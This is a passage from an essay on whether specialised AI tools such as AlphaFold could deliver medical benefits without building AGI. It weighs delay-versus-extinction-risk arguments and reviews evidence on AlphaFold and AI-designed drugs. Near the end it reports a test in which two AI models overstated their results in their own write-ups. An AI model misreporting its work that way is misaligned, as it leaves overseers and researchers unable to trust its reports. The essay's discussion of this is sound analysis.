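| 5% | 0% | 95.0% | 92.5% |

The last row shows that someone who thinks the risk is already below 7.5% cannot justify a ten-year delay by this calculation, even if waiting would make AGI perfectly safe. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. If the risk were exactly 10%, the delay would have to bring it below 3% to be worthwhile. Waiting is therefore justified only if the risk is substantial and people use the time to reduce it enough.

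Some of the assumptions make delay look worse than it is, since AGI would probably not end all death, certainly not on its first day, and tools would save some lives. Delay looks better than it is if we assume that nothing else kills everyone during the ten years and that AGI arrives at the end of them. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who will exist only if we avoid extinction. Counting them would make reducing that risk worth far more.

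Bostrom, who helped to make extinction risk a subject of academic study, argues for moving much faster. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He supposes that people could live about 1,400 more years on average with superintelligence, compared with 40 without it. On those figures, if the only choice were between building it at once and never building it, building it would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. This is a serious problem for von Wendt's version of the case, which might mean never building AGI, but a much smaller one for Aguirre's, which accepts a delay.

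When Bostrom assumes that people can choose the timing of AGI, he usually finds that a delay of less than ten years is best. Many of his scenarios favor what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. The pause comes after development because safety research would go fastest once researchers had the real system to study.

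But his timing model overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 more years of life. This rate is more than three times the one implied by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. In the model, about 22% of people would die during a ten-year delay, instead of about 7.5%. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die later, so the acceptable delay is somewhat longer than the model suggests.

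Bostrom also writes that specialised AI might produce an effective treatment for ageing before AGI exists. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to put off AGI for 50 years. He considers a large drop in deaths just before AGI unlikely, because clinical trials take time. Even so, every life that specialised tools save means one fewer death while waiting for AGI, so people who want to delay AGI have a strong reason to want more tools like AlphaFold soon.

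In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach because it counts only people alive today and mostly ignores what they want. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He believes that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges, in a post introducing his paper, that a full answer would have to include factors he left out, notably the interests of future generations. This is a large omission because counting future generations could easily change his recommendation.

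### Can tools stay tools?

Even people who prefer tools may end up building agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools in the market because they can act without waiting for someone to follow their advice. He also argued that they can learn faster, because they choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. The industry has since moved toward agents, as he expected, and Hassabis told Perrigo in 2025 that AI would become more agent-based over the next few years.

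AlphaFold itself faces little of this pressure, because being able to send emails or order chemicals would not improve its predictions. The pressure is on the work people do around it, such as choosing a protein, reading the prediction and deciding what to test next. A company can save time by giving those steps to a general agent that uses AlphaFold. The same could happen to Scientist AI. If a company connected it to a robotic laboratory and let it run each experiment it proposed, the combined system would be an agent, even though neither part is one alone. A rule that merely permitted tools like AlphaFold would therefore not be enough. It would also need to limit the general systems that use them.

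Aguirre agrees that the market mostly pushes companies towards general agents. Computing costs push a little the other way, because smaller models are cheaper to use for simple tasks. He does not expect that to be enough, so he relies on governments to cap computing power and make companies liable for dangerous combinations, regulation that most companies building agents would have reasons to resist. AlphaFold shows that a tool can be powerful without being an agent, but it gives no reason to expect companies to stop at tools when agents earn more.

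### Narrow tools can be dangerous too

Hassabis's worry about toxins applies to narrow biology tools too, because the danger comes from what a system can do in biology, so it would remain even if nobody ever built AGI.

Aguirre accepts this, and compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. A chainsaw can kill, but it does not decide to attack anyone. That makes a tool easier to govern, because governments can focus on the people who have it. Someone who wants chemical weapons today needs money and a team of chemists willing to break the law. Aguirre worries that AI could provide the chemists' skill without any moral reluctance to help, so he wants strict limits on which powerful systems developers release to the public. Once people can download and modify a system, they can usually remove its safeguards.

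This reply is reasonable, but it makes AlphaFold less useful as a model for future tools. AlphaFold 2 did so much good partly because DeepMind gave it away. Developers might have to restrict access to a more dangerous biology tool, and then fewer scientists would benefit from it.

AGI would not obviously make the problem smaller, since a general system could help a malicious user with many more steps than a narrow one could. Bostrom hopes that a superintelligence with good values would defend people against biological weapons. But he thinks that if death rates change dramatically around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall. Specialised AI could, for example, spread the ability to make new biological weapons. He counts this as a reason not to wait long once AGI is possible. In the illustration above, each percentage point of extinction risk added by dangerous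 tools during the ten-year delay would cancel about one point of the risk removed by waiting. Delaying AGI therefore also requires keeping the most dangerous tools under control in the meantime.

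## What the record shows about medicines and about general AI in science

How much people would lose by waiting for AGI depends partly on what specialised tools achieve in the meantime. DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions in July 2021, long enough ago for economists to measure some of their effects on research, though not yet on patients.

### Use and measured effects

Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used the free AlphaFold database. That total gives equal weight to someone who looked up one protein and someone who changed a whole research programme. Google DeepMind (2025) says that more than 200,000 papers have used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, reach a similar figure, but mostly by following chains of citations from one paper to the next. Their data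 imply that only about 28,000 papers cite the original AlphaFold papers directly for their methods.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also compared AlphaFold's users with other structural biologists. The users submitted new experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate, but published only 2.5% more papers. DeepMind supported the study, although the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, kept full control of the methods and the report. A bigger problem is that the study cannot rule out that productive researchers were quicker to take up AlphaFold.

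Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, avoided much of this problem by comparing proteins instead of people. They used a database of proteins that biologists consider especially important. About 8% of these already had an experimental structure when AlphaFold's predictions came out, so the predictions added little to what biologists knew about them. The rest had no structure until AlphaFold predicted one. Hill and Stein followed the research on about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers on the structures themselves, to see whether work on the previously unsolved proteins grew faster after the release.

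The study compared growth rates because the solved proteins had each attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers as the unsolved ones. If papers on solved proteins rose by 10% and papers on unsolved ones by 32%, the relative increase would be 1.32 / 1.10 − 1, or 20%. The study found a relative increase of 16% to 25%, depending on how it counted papers about several proteins, and by 2024 the increase had reached 35% to 40%. Before the release, research on solved and unsolved proteins had grown at similar rates. Papers on the unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold in 2024, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

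One of their examples comes from the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her group knew that a protein on the egg was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, led the group to suspect that Tmem81 formed a complex with two other sperm proteins, and experiments confirmed this.

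The result is relative, so part of the increase could come from research moving away from well-studied proteins. It is still good evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study.

AlphaFold has not replaced experiments. Hill and Stein found that laboratories kept solving structures at about the same rate as before. In X-ray crystallography, researchers usually start from a similar protein's structure and adjust it to fit their data. For proteins with no similar known structure, more than half of the researchers who named their starting point were using an AlphaFold prediction by early 2024. They still have reason to check the predictions, because in a comparison Hill and Stein cite, about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?*, a hostile but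 detailed review of Hill and Stein's work, only 6% of the structural biologists the pair surveyed said they would usually or always trust a prediction enough to skip the experiment.

The steady total also casts doubt on the 45% to 49% figure. If AlphaFold had made its many users that much more productive, the number of new structures should have risen noticeably. It seems more likely that laboratories that were already busy adopted it first.

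For medicine, the evidence is much thinner. Hill and Stein looked at published experiments that test whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step in developing a drug. They found no detectable shift towards proteins whose structures were previously unsolved. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many such experiments secret, so Hill and Stein could have missed an effect. These proteins may still be useful drug targets. By one estimate, drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of those. Hill and Stein suspect that biologists first have to find out what the previously unsolved proteins do and whether they matter in disease.

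Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers building on AlphaFold were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but they found no such gain for the researchers who used it. The Innovation Growth Lab calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

### Isomorphic's design engine

In February 2026 Isomorphic published results for its design engine, IsoDDE. AlphaFold 3 often fails when a protein and a drug-like molecule differ greatly from its training examples, and much of the opportunity for new drugs involves such cases. On the hardest part of a public test of this weakness, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Its predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets were also highly accurate 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3's.

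IsoDDE can estimate how tightly a molecule will bind as well as where. Isomorphic says it does this better than physics simulations that start from an experimental structure, which IsoDDE does not need. The company also tested it on cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins. For 15 years, researchers had thought cereblon had one main site where drugs could bind. A recent experiment found another, which is hidden until a molecule binds there. IsoDDE located both sites from the amino-acid sequence alone, but the test came after the experiment had found the second one.

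Outside scientists cannot properly check these results. Unlike DeepMind with AlphaFold 2, Isomorphic did the testing itself and released a 27-page report with little about how IsoDDE works. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who develops open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance but said "we know nothing of the details" (*‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Scientific American). Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda pointed out that outsiders don't know how much Isomorphic gained from private data. Gabriele Corso, who helped build a competing open model, doubted that such data was essential, because his team was still making progress with public data.

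IsoDDE's results are probably real, since the tests are public and experts found the results credible. But other researchers cannot use it the way they used AlphaFold 2, so the public will benefit mainly through whatever medicines Isomorphic and its partners produce.

### Waiting for trials

Isomorphic told Fortune (2025) that it would design some drugs of its own, mainly for cancer and immune diseases, and license them out after early human trials. Hassabis said in 2025 that the first trials would start by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). Mugglehead reported that the company's president, Max Jaderberg, said in April that it was preparing for human studies but gave no firm date. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs announced positive preclinical results, from before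 any tests in people, but gave no data. Pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) reported that the company had still not moved a candidate into trials.

A year's delay is unremarkable in an industry where a new drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion to develop. But it suggests some caution about Hassabis's larger forecasts, because he knows Isomorphic's plans better than almost anyone and his estimate was still wrong by at least a year.

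Other companies are further ahead than Isomorphic, but no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic*. The table compares three of the leading candidates with Isomorphic's.

| Candidate | Disease | What AI did | Stage in November 2026 | Next step |
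|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped assess more than 13,000 compounds, alongside physics simulation | FDA review | Decision due early 2027 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Optimised an antibody | Phase 3 | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 | Results around October 2029 |
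| Isomorphic's own drugs | Cancer and immune diseases | Designs the molecules | Preclinical | First human trial |

Zasocitinib clearly works. In two large trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. But it is a doubtful example of AI drug discovery. Researchers already knew its target, and the research president of Nimbus, which discovered the drug, rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even this success will have taken about seven years to reach a regulatory decision.

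Rentosertib would be better evidence, because Insilico used generative AI to propose both the protein to block and the molecule to block it with. In a trial of 71 patients over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to establish that the drug works. Insilico dosed the first Phase 3 patient in September 2026 and plans to treat about 320 people for a year.

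*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in Phase 1, but that the advantage may not last into later trials. One AI-identified drug from Verge Genomics, for the nerve disease ALS, got no further than an early trial. According to the FDA's general figures, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2, and 25% to 30% pass Phase 3. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering trials a 6% to 7% chance of passing all three. If AI made every drug pass Phase 1 and changed nothing else, that chance would rise only to between 8% and 10%.

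Most drugs fail when doctors test whether they help patients, and a predicted structure cannot show whether they will. Better predictions also cannot remove the time trials take. Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, told Fortune (2026) that AI might eventually take five years off drug discovery, but that companies could not bypass safety trials in people. According to the FDA's figures, the three phases of trials take very roughly two to seven years, not including review. Hassabis's hope of curing all diseases in ten years or somewhat more therefore leaves time for only a few rounds of trials. Drugs developed with AGI would take much the same time to test, although AGI could save a lot of time overall if it chose better targets and fewer trials failed.

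### Would general agents do more for health?

Some people expect general agents that can do many human jobs to improve health far more than AlphaFold. They argue that medicine needs a system for developing, manufacturing and delivering new treatments as well as better research. More medical research in 1925, for example, would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because MRI also needed industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale liquid helium production. On this view, agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so developers cannot remove the danger without losing much of the benefit.

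Others, including Aguirre, answer that people can develop medical AI separately from AGI. The evidence from drug development supports the first part of the argument for agents, since predicted structures have not yet visibly increased early drug work and many obstacles come after that stage. That does not mean one system must deal with all of them. A hospital could use a limited tool to find patients for a trial, and a manufacturer could use another to plan production. Even if digital agents designed a helium plant well, they would still need people and machines to build it. General agents would have the greatest advantage where nobody knows in advance which task needs doing, as is often the case in biology.

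### Proofs, enzymes and a new training method

In 2024 Hassabis thought AI could not yet come up with the right question or hypothesis. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, most clearly in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need, which had been open since the late 1970s.

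All these proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so nobody has to trust the company or wait for a trial to know they are correct. The proofs show that AI can have original ideas about very hard problems, so it is no longer reasonable to say that it can only rearrange what people already know. But people had chosen these problems long before and the AI could check its answers by computer, advantages that are rare in biology.

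An example from biology is harder to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 agents running on its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

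If the agents worked as Anthropic described, they did in a day work that a specialist team considered worth publishing. The dispute makes it difficult to know how much credit the agents deserve. In early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do, and, as with CRISPR, finding the system may be easier than working out its uses.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could invent something. It asked two models to devise an AI training method that worked as well as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task, but they were not inventing the method because they already knew of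 it.

This was one task, and models are improving so quickly that the result may soon be out of date. It still matters for the medical argument, because experiments on AI run entirely on computers and produce answers much faster than clinical trials do. A system that overstates its results would be a particular problem in medicine, where it can take years to find out that a claim is wrong.

### Jumper's move and Isomorphic's agents

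In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. He gave no reason, and Anthropic did not disclose his role, according to 听雨 (2026) in *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将*. He had recently been working on AI coding at Google, and Anthropic is strong in coding and has also invested heavily in the life sciences. His move could have been about either or neither, so it doesn't show that one of AlphaFold's creators now thinks general models are the better way to do science.

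DeepMind has also broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (August 2026) that some members went to Isomorphic and others to different projects at Google. DeepMind said that many of them had moved more than a year earlier. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest, was not surprised, because the team had achieved what it set out to do. He also said that related problems remained unsolved, such as how proteins change shape as they work. These would be natural subjects for some of the further AlphaFolds that Hassabis wants.

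DeepMind's science programme is moving towards agents that generate hypotheses, as Kohli describes, and Isomorphic already combines agents with specialised models. 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026), an enthusiastic account of a report by Jaderberg, explains how Isomorphic's design agent works. A drug designer specifies the target and the properties the drug should have, such as how well it dissolves and how selectively it acts. The agent then searches for two to four days, first trying many kinds of molecule and later concentrating on the most promising. Conventional screening tests at most about a billion compounds, out of perhaps 10^60 that could in theory be drugs.

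Isomorphic says that the resulting molecules compared very well with ones that human experts had taken three to five years to develop, and that some of them open previously unknown pockets in proteins. Laboratory tests can confirm that a molecule binds to a protein and has the intended effect on it, but only clinical trials can show whether it helps patients. Isomorphic identifies the protein in its main example only as "Target D", so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

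An agent that only searches for molecules that meet a human specification is still narrow, no matter how independently it works. Aguirre could accept it as a tool, with suitable guarantees. Isomorphic's November announcement describes broader agents that reason about complex biological systems, but the company did not explain how general they are. If they depend on a general-purpose model to decide which proteins to target, Isomorphic's drugs will be partly an achievement of general AI, and Hassabis will have a better example for his argument than AlphaFold.
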